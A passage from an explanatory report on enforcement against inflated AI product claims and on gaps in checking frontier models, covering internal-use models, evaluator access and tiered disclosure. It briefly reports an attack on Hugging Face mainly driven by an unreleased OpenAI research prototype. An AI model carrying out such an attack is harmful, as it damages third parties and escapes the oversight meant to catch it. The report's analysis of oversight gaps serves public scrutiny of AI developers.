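| DoNotPay | FTC, 2024–25 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| Evolv | FTC, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
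| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million payment |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Order to stop, no penalty |

In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

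None of these defendants develops leading general-purpose models. The FTC demanded information from OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic disclosed an FTC inquiry in its share prospectus, but an inquiry isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

None of the cases concerned a claim that a powerful model was safe to release, either. Two came close. Evolv's scanners were meant to protect people, but in 2022 one failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at a school. The other case was a 2024 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI summaries of patients' records. The state's attorney general accused the company of misleading hospitals by advertising fewer than one severe error per 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

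The sums are small partly because the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, though it can if the company later breaks an FTC order. The cases were also relatively easy to prove. Investigators could check whether Delphia used its clients' data or count how many orders Presto's staff took. To prove that a developer overstated its safeguards against weapons misuse, a regulator would need experts and access to the model.

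These laws are also a poor remedy for underclaiming. A customer who receives a stronger model than the company described has little to complain about, even if the model's unexpected abilities endanger other people. The SEC could act if the company hid an important risk from investors, but it would have to show that the company misled them.

### What remains unchecked

The largest gap is in checking models that companies use internally. The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A check that begins a month before launch would have missed it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

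Outsiders also rarely know how hard a company tried to draw out a dangerous ability. To find out, they would need to see the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training that testers used, then try to improve on the result. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to match the efforts that real attackers might make, and generally to involve independent evaluators. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Even good evaluators may not find much in a few days, especially if the version of the model they test still refuses dangerous requests.

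Companies limit access partly to keep dangerous details from criminals and research methods from competitors. OpenAI, for example, restricted quotations from its models' reasoning to protect intellectual property. Letting more people use an unreleased model also gives people more chances to steal it, and answering investigators' questions takes time from staff who may be dealing with an emergency.

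These are better reasons for withholding material from the public than from a few vetted evaluators who have agreed to keep it secret. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which evaluators or officials see more than the public does. OpenAI did something similar when it let METR read more than a thousand unedited records but publish only 30 quotations from the models' reasoning. But OpenAI chose both the investigators and the period they could examine.
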